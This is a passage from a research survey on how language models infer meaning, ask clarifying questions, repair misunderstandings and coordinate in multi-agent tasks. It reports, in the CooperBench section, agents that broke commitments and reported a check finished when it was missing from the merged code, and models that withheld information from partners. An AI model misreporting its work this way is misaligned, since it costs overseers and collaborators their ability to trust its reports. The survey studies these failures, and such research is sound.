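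PragReST is better evidence for inference, because its models improved on tests whose questions they hadn't trained on, and improved more when they had practised comparing alternatives. It still isn't decisive, because the models invented their own practice scenes, which probably resembled situations they already knew, and a written comparison of alternatives may not have produced the answer that followed it.

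The example of the two faces suggests a more direct test. If the speaker has no word for hats, a listener who infers should become less sure that "glasses" means "no hat", while one who has merely learned that "glasses" usually means "only glasses" won't change its answer. Researchers could run such tests with invented objects and words, changing only what the speaker was able to say. The benchmarks here don't vary the speaker's options, so their scores probably mix inference with recognition in unknown proportions.

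### Are human theories the right standard?

Others object to the comparison with people. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that theories in Grice's tradition rest on assumptions about human speakers that don't suit systems built to predict text. He prefers probabilistic models such as RSA, which treat communication as an optimisation problem. In the published version (2026), he also criticises researchers for replacing human participants with language models while neglecting how people's communication changes when they talk to machines.

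The change he recommends is smaller than it sounds, since Scontras and colleagues describe RSA as a direct formalisation of Grice's idea. But RSA has an advantage here, because it can account for differences in how much effort an utterance takes each speaker. A person who adds a detail has made an effort, so a listener can reasonably assume that the detail matters. Adding words takes a language model very little effort. The maxim of Quantity therefore explains why GPT-5.2's extra details about the baskets could mislead a human listener, but not why the model added them.

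When the model is the listener, it is hard to avoid judging its interpretations by a human standard. If someone tells an assistant that their parents are coming to dinner, the right interpretation is whatever that person meant. People work out such meanings roughly as Grice described, but the assistant may reach the same answer by a very different process.

Researchers have to measure how people interpret a machine's words. In a 2024 experiment that Das and colleagues cite, listeners read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a person, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable. The drone supervisors readily filled in what their assistant left out, but they had been told that it was a teammate and had received the same briefing. They rated it no more competent or trustworthy than the other group rated theirs. This suggests that people will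 fill in what a machine leaves out if they know what information they share with it, whether or not they think it is especially clever.

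## Checking and repairing understanding during a conversation

A listener's best guess about what someone means can still be wrong, so partners need ways to notice and fix misunderstandings. The moves that make up conversational grounding do this, and most take only a few words.

Suppose Nadia tells an assistant, "Send Tom the report." In Clark and Brennan's terms, she has presented a request, and the assistant still has to show that it has understood. It finds two versions of the report and asks, "Do you mean the draft or the final version?" This is a clarification. Nadia says the final one, and the assistant acknowledges her answer with "Got it." It then asks, "Should I copy in his manager, like last time?" This is a follow-up, because it builds on a request the assistant has already understood. Nadia says no. The assistant tells her an email to Tom Reyes is ready, and she answers, "No,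 I meant Tom Baker." This is a repair, because it corrects a misunderstanding that has already happened. The assistant changes the address and sends the email.

An assistant that assumes it has understood would handle the same request in one step. It would attach the draft, because Nadia opened that file last, and send it to Tom Reyes with a summary she never asked for. If she learned that he was the wrong Tom only when he replied, she could still explain what she meant, but it would be too late to take the email back.

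*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and language models check or show understanding in conversation. The study used 300 recorded conversations in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. GPT-3.5 was given the conversation up to each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, and wrote its own message in its place. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification, a follow-up or a plain acknowledgement. When a student said that leading her class was like being "the president or mayor", the teacher checked by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student.

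That result is now mainly of historical interest, but one detail still matters for anyone trying to fix the problem with a prompt. When told to ask more questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups in 42% of its messages in the support conversations, up from 11% and well above the human 28%, but it still often asked them at points where a human supporter would not have.

### Who does the checking in real conversations

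Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, turned to logs of real use. Two of their collections, WildChat and Bing Chat, record people talking to OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. The researchers sorted the moves by what they indicate about the state of understanding:

| State of understanding | Move | In Nadia's case |
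|---|---|---|
| Advancing: the partners seem to understand each other | Next turn | The assistant sends the report |
| | Acknowledgement | "Got it" |
| | Follow-up | "Should I copy in his manager?" |
| Disambiguating: the meaning is uncertain | Clarification | "Do you mean the draft or the final version?" |
| | Over-response | The assistant sends both versions and a summary |
| Addressing: something has gone wrong | Repair | "No, I meant Tom Baker" |
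| | Reformulation | Nadia makes the same request in other words |
| | Restart | Nadia gives up and tries again in a new conversation |

An over-response counts as disambiguating because an answer that covers several readings is more likely to include the right one. The models over-responded in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. They clarified in 2% of their turns, while the people talking to them clarified in 6%. People also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models.

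These comparisons make the models look worse than they should. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the models asked no less often than people in the same role. And a user's follow-up is often another request, such as "Can you make it longer?", which an assistant has little reason to make. It is more informative to compare how much correcting people had to do. Repairs and reformulations made up about 23% of people's turns with a model and about 7% with a human assistant, though this comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the collections. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts of something they had tried in the previous half hour.

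Trouble also tended to continue. In WildChat, a person's first turn had a 12% chance of being an addressing move, and when it was, the next turn had a 30% chance of being one too. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. The first failure may not have caused the second, since some requests are beyond a model's abilities and some people are harder to satisfy. Still, an early correction is a useful warning that the conversation may be going wrong.

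To build a benchmark called RIFTS, the researchers then trained a small model to predict, from a person's message alone, which kind of move that person would make next. Its predictions were only somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers kept 1,740 WildChat messages for which the prediction was confident and correct. A model being tested passes if it asks a follow-up question where the person went on to advance the conversation, asks for clarification where the person went on to address something or clear up an ambiguity, and simply answers in all other cases. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification, while a request to convert one programming data type into another doesn't.

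On RIFTS, GPT-4o and o3-mini each scored about 25% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27%, all below the 33% expected from choosing at random. Across the models tested, 96% of responses were right when no question was needed, compared with about 2% when one was. A small Llama model reached 54% when a forecaster chose whether to tell it to clarify or follow up. This probably overstates the benefit, because a similar forecaster had selected the test messages. Some of the expected responses are also debatable. RIFTS treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarification, but many people would rather see a list of common causes first. Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how much a wrong guess would matter. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published RIFTS scores for this year's models.

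### Why training might discourage questions

In ordinary preference training, a rater compares two replies to the same message without seeing how the conversation continues. Suppose three people ask who won the cup final, two meaning the men's match and one the women's. Answering about the men's match satisfies two of them immediately, while asking which match they mean would lead all three to the right answer one turn later. Because the rater doesn't see that later turn, they will tend to choose the direct answer, and training will make such answers more likely.

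*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposed judging a clarifying question by the final answer it leads to. Simulated users answer the question, the model replies again, and each annotator's preference depends on whether the final answer fits what that annotator meant. In the cup final example, annotators would now prefer the clarifying question.

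Some evidence from small, old models suggests that preference training affects grounding. In their 2023 experiments, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. Supervised fine-tuning did not consistently change how well the timing of the model's grounding moves matched people's. During direct preference optimisation, the match got worse for clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements. Llama models that had learned from human preferences showed a similar decline. In Mistral's preference data, questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones.

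The evidence that preference training suppresses these moves is mixed. In the support conversations, Mistral's follow-ups fell from 20% of messages to 16% after preference optimisation, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifications were too rare in both versions to compare. Preference training had a clearer effect on the timing of these moves, which is harder to correct by rewarding a model for every question it asks.

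### After the question, and after the objection

Assistants now ask more questions before they answer, and this creates a different problem. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before making a recommendation. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

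People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, mistakes included. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Suppose someone needs a new lock fitted within a week. The assistant asks whether they want to fit it themselves or hire someone, they choose to hire someone, and it recommends an installer who is available in ten days. The recommendation matches their answer, so they can easily overlook the missed deadline. The questions also made the recommendations more personal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more fitting answer.

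A person who does object may still fail to repair the misunderstanding. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, April 2026) tested five models on about 5,100 mathematical word problems, roughly half of which had no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 98% of the answerable problems but responded appropriately to only 42% of the unanswerable ones. In about 70% of its wrong answers to the unanswerable problems, it noted that something was wrong and then answered anyway. The instruction to put a final answer in a box may have encouraged this.

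The researchers then challenged every answer by asking "Are you sure?", questioning the specific answer, or proposing the number 36 instead. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but it also kept over 70% of its wrong answers. A DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers to solvable problems but abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct ones. A person who doesn't already know the answer therefore can't tell from a model's response to an objection whether its final answer is right.

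### Agents that have to work together

When two agents work on a joint task, researchers can check whether they understood each other by examining what they produced. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave each agent in a pair a different feature to add to the same software project. In each of the 652 tasks, the two features were compatible in principle but required changes to overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project, saw only its own assignment and could message its partner at any time. A program then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

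Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as a single agent that had to add both features. Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes but did not significantly change the success rate. The agents were good at using messages to agree on who would edit which lines, and conflicts were much less common when the first message contained a plan (29%, compared with 52% when it didn't). They were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use.

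The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why the partners had failed to coordinate:

- In 42%, an agent had a wrong picture of its partner's work. The partner had said what it was doing, and the agent carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
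- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange information. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got a reply.

So in most of these failures, more messages would not have helped. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which usually gain from an extra member, but they didn't test people on these tasks. Two people might also work more slowly if they split closely connected code and couldn't see each other's work.

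*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, May 2026) tested commitments more directly. In its game, two agents buy materials from a shared supply for private projects. Each agent can send up to five messages before both buy at the same time. If their orders exceed the supply, neither earns anything. For example, with six units of stone available, one agent might propose to take two and leave four. If its partner agrees and orders four, but the first agent orders three, both get nothing. Each pair played four rounds.

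Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could each find the best joint plan when working alone with full information. Pairs of agents did clearly better when they could exchange messages. When their goals conflicted most, they earned 63% of the best possible joint reward with messages and 18% without. But even with messages, pairs often missed the best plan. Of the rounds in which the pair asked for too much, a language model labelled 42% as containing an abandoned agreement. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then worked out a new one in its private notes without referring to its proposal.

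To find out how much of this came from missing information, the researchers showed both agents all the projects before they began to talk. They did this for pairs of GPT-5 mini and Qwen:

| | Projects private | Projects shown to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agent misjudged its partner's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds that reached the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |

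Giving the negotiating agents full information almost eliminated their mistakes about their partner but hardly changed how often they broke commitments. This is compatible with the CooperBench result, in which agents misjudged partners who had told them their plans. The negotiating agents received the information in their instructions, which they may have relied on more than they would have relied on a partner's message.

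The agents were good at repairing failures they could see. After a round where they asked for too much, they almost never repeated the same purchases, and 83% of the next rounds earned something. After a round that merely went worse than it could have, they repeated the same purchases 29% of the time. Showing both agents the projects made this repetition more common.

However, an agent may understand an agreement perfectly and still break it for a larger reward, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate such cases from misunderstandings. Their labels for abandoned agreements and misjudged partners also agreed only moderately with human labels. Silence is ambiguous in the same way. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that several widely used models withheld information from partners even though they lost nothing by sharing it and their instructions were to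 maximise the group's revenue. The same models performed almost perfectly when a program did the sharing for them. A small bonus for sharing helped these models, whereas models that had trouble with the task itself needed explicit steps to follow.

In November 2026, Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, reported on 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents solving four kinds of puzzle. In one, an agent sees a map and directs a partner who can move but can't see it. The pairs succeeded 60.5% of the time, ranging from 34% when they had to describe tangrams to 80% when they had to find the differences between two scenes. GPT-4o also listed the errors in the conversations, and the researchers grouped the resulting 1,621 errors by similarity:

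| Type | Failure | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misreading the image | 5.6% |
| | Faulty spatial reasoning | 6.0% |
| Adaptation | Losing track of what the pair has tried | 15.1% |
| | Ignoring feedback | 21.2% |
| Coordination | Not checking the state of the task | 34.7% |
| | Vague or redundant messages | 17.4% |

Only vague or redundant messages are clearly failures to exchange information. The checking failures include cases where the partners lost their shared understanding of the task and cases where they declared it finished too early, so this category doesn't separately measure failures to model the partner. Broken commitments have no category of their own.

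The most common errors weren't the most damaging. Checking failures appeared more often in successful conversations than in failed ones, perhaps because pairs that checked more had more chances to get a check wrong. Ignored feedback, by contrast, appeared in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. One agent submitted a sequence of four symbols, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence and then submitted the first one again. When the researchers added instructions such as changing strategy after two failures and asking a targeted question when something was unclear, the success rate rose to 70.5%. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

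### Have newer models closed the gap?

The CooperBench benchmark offers the best comparison over time. In May 2026, the project behind it (CooperBench, 2026) reported results for GPT-5.5 agents that could share their work through Git, a tool that records and merges changes to code. In September, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents with single ones on 47 of the benchmark's tasks.

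| | Model | Single agent | Ordinary pair | Pair with added structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues, January | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about twice the pair's score | about 25% | not tested |
| CooperBench, May | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |
| Du and colleagues, September | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 pairs had nearly caught up with single agents, while Claude Opus 4.6 pairs still solved only half as many tasks as single agents did. The models alone can't explain this difference, because the software around the agents also affects scores. On 50 tasks in the May tests, changing that software lowered the pairs' score from 50% to 42% and left single agents at about 55%. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks from their main comparison because they were broken, so the earlier percentages may be too low, though pairs and single agents were given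 the same tasks.

Even the GPT-5.5 pairs ended up with identical code in 32% of cases, because each agent had copied the other's changes until both had one feature and neither had the second. Teams did better when a lead agent combined the work and both agents used a shared task list and notes. On a 50-task sample, removing the notes cut the number of solved tasks from 31 to 15. These teams avoided part of the grounding problem by making one agent responsible for the final result.

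Other tests also suggest that the most capable models are improving. *CoCoBench* (2026), published in August, tests planning by teams of simulated robots. Average success fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up comparatively well. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), from November, reports that the most capable coding agents beat earlier methods in two cooperative games but not in the card game Hanabi. Neither result shows whether these models would notice that a partner had misunderstood them in open conversation. No one seems to have repeated the negotiation game or PARLEY with the leading models of late 2026.

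When agents break commitments, it may be more effective to stop relying on them to remember. Du and colleagues had agents turn recurring problems into rules, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes code that others depend on, and then gave these rules to new agents on new projects. Agents without the rules passed 25.4% of the tests, agents that could read them passed 34.6%, and agents whose software also enforced them passed 41.2%. The advantage of enforcement over reading is uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from under one percentage point to almost 16. But people can inspect and change a written rule, which they can't do with a promise that an agent made in a message and then ignored.

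## Learning what a person wants, and deciding when to ask

An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants can ask them, act on its best guess, or watch what they do next. The best choice depends on how unsure the assistant is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Researchers first studied this trade-off in robots that learn from what a person does, and later in assistants that can ask.

Inverse reinforcement learning works out people's goals by watching them. It assumes that people act efficiently to get what they want, and looks for the goal that best explains their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with building a helpful robot this way. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could start wanting coffee itself, when it should learn to make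 coffee for them. The harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

To allow for teaching and asking, they proposed the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a person and an assistant. The person's goal, θ, is drawn at random at the start. The person sees θ, while the assistant knows only how likely each possible goal is. At every step, both players see the state of the world, s. The person chooses an action h, the assistant chooses an action r, and each then sees the other's choice. Both receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ). The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the person's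 possible goals.

Because the assistant and the person share a reward, the model doesn't need separate rules that make the assistant learn or the person teach. The assistant needs to know θ to earn a high reward, and the person earns more if the assistant knows it. The shared reward is also the model's strongest assumption. In preference training, for example, the rater may have a different goal from the person who later uses the assistant.

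### Why efficient behaviour can teach badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show the value of teaching. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude from this only that θ is below 0.5. If it initially considered every value equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples. But if the person makes one item of each kind, the same robot concludes that they value both equally.

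| Person makes | Worth to the person | Robot makes | Worth to the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.10 later. Making only staples brings a total of 92(1 − θ), making only paperclips brings 92θ, and making one of each followed by 50 of each always brings 51. The person should therefore start with one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that when a robot expects a person to act optimally in isolation, doing so isn't always the person's best response. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from a system's assumptions about them, because doing so gets those users better results.

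In another simulation, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. An instructive demonstration visited more than one good area. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations. However, the simulated person knew exactly how the robot learned, which a real person wouldn't.

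How much the robot learned also depended on how well it expected the person to choose. It learned most when it expected them to choose well usually, but not always. It learned nothing from the person's path if it expected them to move at random, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't tell apart the many goals that would lead to the same path.

### Reading an action as a message

Teaching works better if the assistant knows that it is being taught. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this into the assistance game. In their model, the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets those actions with that in mind, much as a listener in the Rational Speech Act model reasons about a speaker.

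If the robot's current belief about the goal is b, a person with goal θ chooses action h with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, b, h, r; θ)). Q is the best total reward the pair can expect after that action, and β sets how consistently the person picks the best option. The robot then multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have chosen h. An action that corrects a mistaken belief leads to better teamwork, so it has a higher Q and the person is more likely to choose it. The person's choices depend on how the robot will interpret them, and the robot's interpretation depends on how it expects the person to choose, so a solution is an equilibrium in which the choices and interpretations are consistent with each other.

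In one example, a person wants either soup or salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach, which would spoil the soup. The person wants soup, but the robot assigns a higher probability to salad. The person does nothing on their second turn.

A literal robot assumes that people behave as if it already knew their goal. Such a person could just as well wait and let the robot work, whichever dish they wanted, so waiting tells it nothing. If it thought salad was 80% likely before, it still does. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would probably have added the spinach. Suppose a person who wants salad would wait 10% of the time, and a person who wants soup 90% of the time. The probability of soup is now

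0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

and the robot can start on the soup. The person does the same thing in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot understands it.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a game with four recipes, in which the robot had no idea at first which one the person wanted. With β at 5, a person who taught the robot and a robot that interpreted pragmatically cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a person who ignored what the robot was learning and a robot that interpreted literally. Both the person and the robot differed between the two pairs, so these figures don't separate the effect of teaching from that of interpretation. The advantage was much smaller when the person acted less consistently, with success rates of 29% and 24% at a β of 1.

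Games like this are hard to solve because the person could follow any rule that assigns an action to each goal, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids searching through every rule by using the fact that the person knows the goal. Once the robot's plan is fixed, a program can therefore calculate the person's best action directly. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

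In their kitchen, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need bread and meat. Someone who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, but someone who wants a sandwich wastes a turn doing nothing, because starting with bread or meat wouldn't show the robot which dish they want. So waiting means "sandwich" here, although it meant "soup" in the other kitchen, because the meaning of an action, like that of a word, depends on what the person could have done instead.

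### When each side expects a different code

The same game can also have more than one equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to get a robot to pick up a blue or a red object. This is Lewis's signalling game with buttons instead of lights. The obvious code is to press the button that matches the object's colour, but the reverse would also work. If the person and the robot assume different codes, the robot picks up the wrong object every time.

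People are good at settling on the obvious option in such cases, but nothing in the equations makes a robot prefer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem for later work. Their best pair of strategies assumes that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly before the game begins, and they acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow the plan.

A related mismatch occurs when a robot expects lessons from someone who is merely doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that this always leads to worse performance than the reverse mistake, in which the person is teaching but the robot assumes they are merely doing the task. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, pairs cooked the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person taught, even if the person sometimes chose badly. Success fell to about 70% when the person was rational but didn't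 teach, and to about 40% when the person was neither rational nor teaching.

The literal reading therefore seems the safer default for a designer who doesn't know how people will behave. Whether people teach robots this way is unclear. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs in a pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary.

### What a question is worth

Asking in words avoids much of this guesswork. It also takes up the person's time, so the assistant needs to know when a question is worth it. Decision theory gives a standard answer:

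value of a question = expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now − cost of asking

Suppose someone tells an assistant to email Tom, and there are two Toms. The assistant thinks they mean the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Emailing the right Tom is worth 1 and emailing the wrong one is worth −1. Emailing the first Tom without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the assistant asks first and the answer is perfectly reliable, the expected value rises to 1, minus the inconvenience of being asked. Asking is therefore better if that inconvenience is less than 0.8.

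A less reliable answer is worth less. If the answer is right 80% of the time, whichever Tom the person means, acting on it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Acting without asking is worth 0.2, so the question is worth asking only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.4. If the answer is right 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant would have been right that often anyway.

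A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. If someone asks an assistant to book a birthday dinner for themselves and their parents, the assistant may not know which parent's birthday it is. Asking would settle this, but the answer has no value if the assistant would book the same table for three either way.

The calculation changes if the person can correct a wrong guess before it does any harm. Suppose a question and a correction each reduce the value of the result by 0.1. Asking first then leaves 0.9, while acting first leaves 0.96 on average, because the person has to correct the assistant only 40% of the time. An assistant should therefore be more willing to guess when it shows someone a draft than when it sends an email. Clark and Brennan's criterion for stopping, that understanding is sufficient for current purposes, can be read as a rough version of this calculation.

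*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once. Besides taking time to read, a question about one task uses attention that another may need. An agent may therefore do better to look for the missing information itself, or to continue with other work while it waits for a reply.

### Having a language model estimate the value

Two Toms are easy to list, but most requests could mean many things, and nobody can write them all down in advance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, had a language model estimate the quantities in the formula. Their method, REVOIR, appeared in September and needs no extra training. For ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

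1. The model lists five things the person might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and scores it against each possible meaning. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a person with each meaning would give, updates the probabilities, and drafts and scores a new answer.
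4. If the best question has a higher expected value than answering now, after subtracting the cost, the model asks it. Otherwise it answers.

The effort required of the person depends on how many words they have to read and write. When the person can correct an answer, the model also simulates the corrections.

One test question was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several right answers because the film has several versions. The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with simulated users. The ordinary agent reasons in writing and decides for itself whether to ask. The information-gain version of REVOIR picks questions by how much uncertainty they remove, whether or not they improve the answer. Both versions had the same word budget here. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

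| Method | Questions, when the answer is final | Correctness | Questions + corrections, when the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Ordinary agent | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR, information gain | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.57 |

The differences in correctness are small, partly because even a model that had the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.62. The difference in the number of questions is clearer. REVOIR asked less than half as many once it could rely on corrections, as it should according to the calculation, while the ordinary agent asked slightly more.

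The advantage was larger in a test where a simulated household robot prepared meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other people's preferences to learn from. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR even scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

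A model can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by answering every interpretation of a question. When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. With its reasoning turned up, its direct answers outscored all the methods that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length, but when the user wants a fact, a short list may well be better than a clarifying question. This approach wouldn't help with the two Toms, because emailing both would send one of them something he shouldn't have.

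Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, took a different approach in June and trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent. The training reward measures how much an exchange shifts the model's belief towards what the customer really wants:

reward = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

Here G is a written description of the customer's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. Not asking scores zero, a useful question scores above zero, and a distracting one can score below zero.

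Deng and colleagues used a simulated customer who reveals information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. If the customer explained everything after any question, the model could earn the reward by asking vague ones. They trained the model on retail tasks and tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. A model nearly five times as large, without this training, asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the average success rate.

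The tests were small, and the average gain amounts to fewer than two of the 115 retail tasks and three of the 50 airline tasks, although all five agents improved. There was also little that asking questions could fix. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without the trained model and 17.8% with it, but it reached only 18% when it received the customer's full intentions at the start, so most of its failures weren't caused by not knowing what the customer wanted. Asking more questions helped up to a point, after which success levelled off or fell, especially on the airline tasks.

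In theory, leaving aside the burden of asking, more information can't make an ideal assistant perform worse on average, because it can ignore an answer it doesn't need. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly. Deng and colleagues suggest that real agents lose track of the task when the conversation fills with irrelevant exchanges.

### When models ask, and when people do

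Ordinary models don't do this calculation, but they might still ask at roughly the right times. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, January 2026) tests this with a reference game. The model sees three grids of coloured squares and has to choose the one that fits a person's description, such as "Bottom left is bright pink". To measure the model's confidence, the researchers had it choose five times and counted how often it gave the same answer. They then ran the game again and told the model to ask for clarification if it was uncertain.

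GPT-5 mini asked in 13% of rounds, and more often when the grids looked alike. In the rounds where it asked, it had been right only 71% of the time in the first run, compared with 91% overall, so it tended to ask when it needed help. Qwen2.5-VL 72B asked in 24% of rounds, but no more often when the grids looked alike. Only 42% of its questions were relevant, and many were vague, such as asking which grid the person meant. When a researcher answered them, the model became slightly more confident, but its accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%. The 7-billion-parameter version almost never asked.

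These results don't show how often a model should ask. One way to judge that is to look at people. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 conversations from the building game Minecraft. In each one, an architect who can't place blocks tells a builder who can't see the plan what to build.

The builders almost never asked about ambiguous references, such as "this" or "the red end". Of 40 such phrases, only one had a clarification question near it. The builders asked about the task instead, for example "what color blocks?" They also often placed the blocks first and then checked with "like that?"

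Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to places or objects, while the builders asked about none. Unlike the builders, the models never acted first and then checked. The numbers are small, and only one person judged which questions were relevant. The models were also told to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear, which probably explains some of the difference.

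The builders' habits make sense because asking a question would usually gain them little. When an architect says "that's perfect", it rarely matters exactly what "that" refers to. A misplaced block is easy to remove, so acting first and checking afterwards takes little effort. Sometimes this fails, as when one builder guessed at the meaning of "the same thing on the other side" and then had to make extensive changes. A model that copied the builders would do well at tasks that are easy to undo, but badly at tasks like sending emails, which are hard to undo.

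The evidence on whether reasoning makes models ask more is mixed. Madge and colleagues found that telling Llama 2 to think step by step increased its questions from 276 to 303, or to 327 when it was also given an example. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very little once its reasoning effort was set above "low". The example given to Llama 2 showed reasoning that led to a question, whereas GPT-5.4 mini could use its extra reasoning to improve its answer instead, and seems to have done so.

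Newer models had become more willing to ask by 2025. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 500 simulated requests, each missing some crucial information. The average score for asking about it was 24%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest at the time, scored between 62% and 81%. However, the test rewards questions no matter how much they inconvenience the person. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer the model's best guess.

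### When the assistant is wrong about the person

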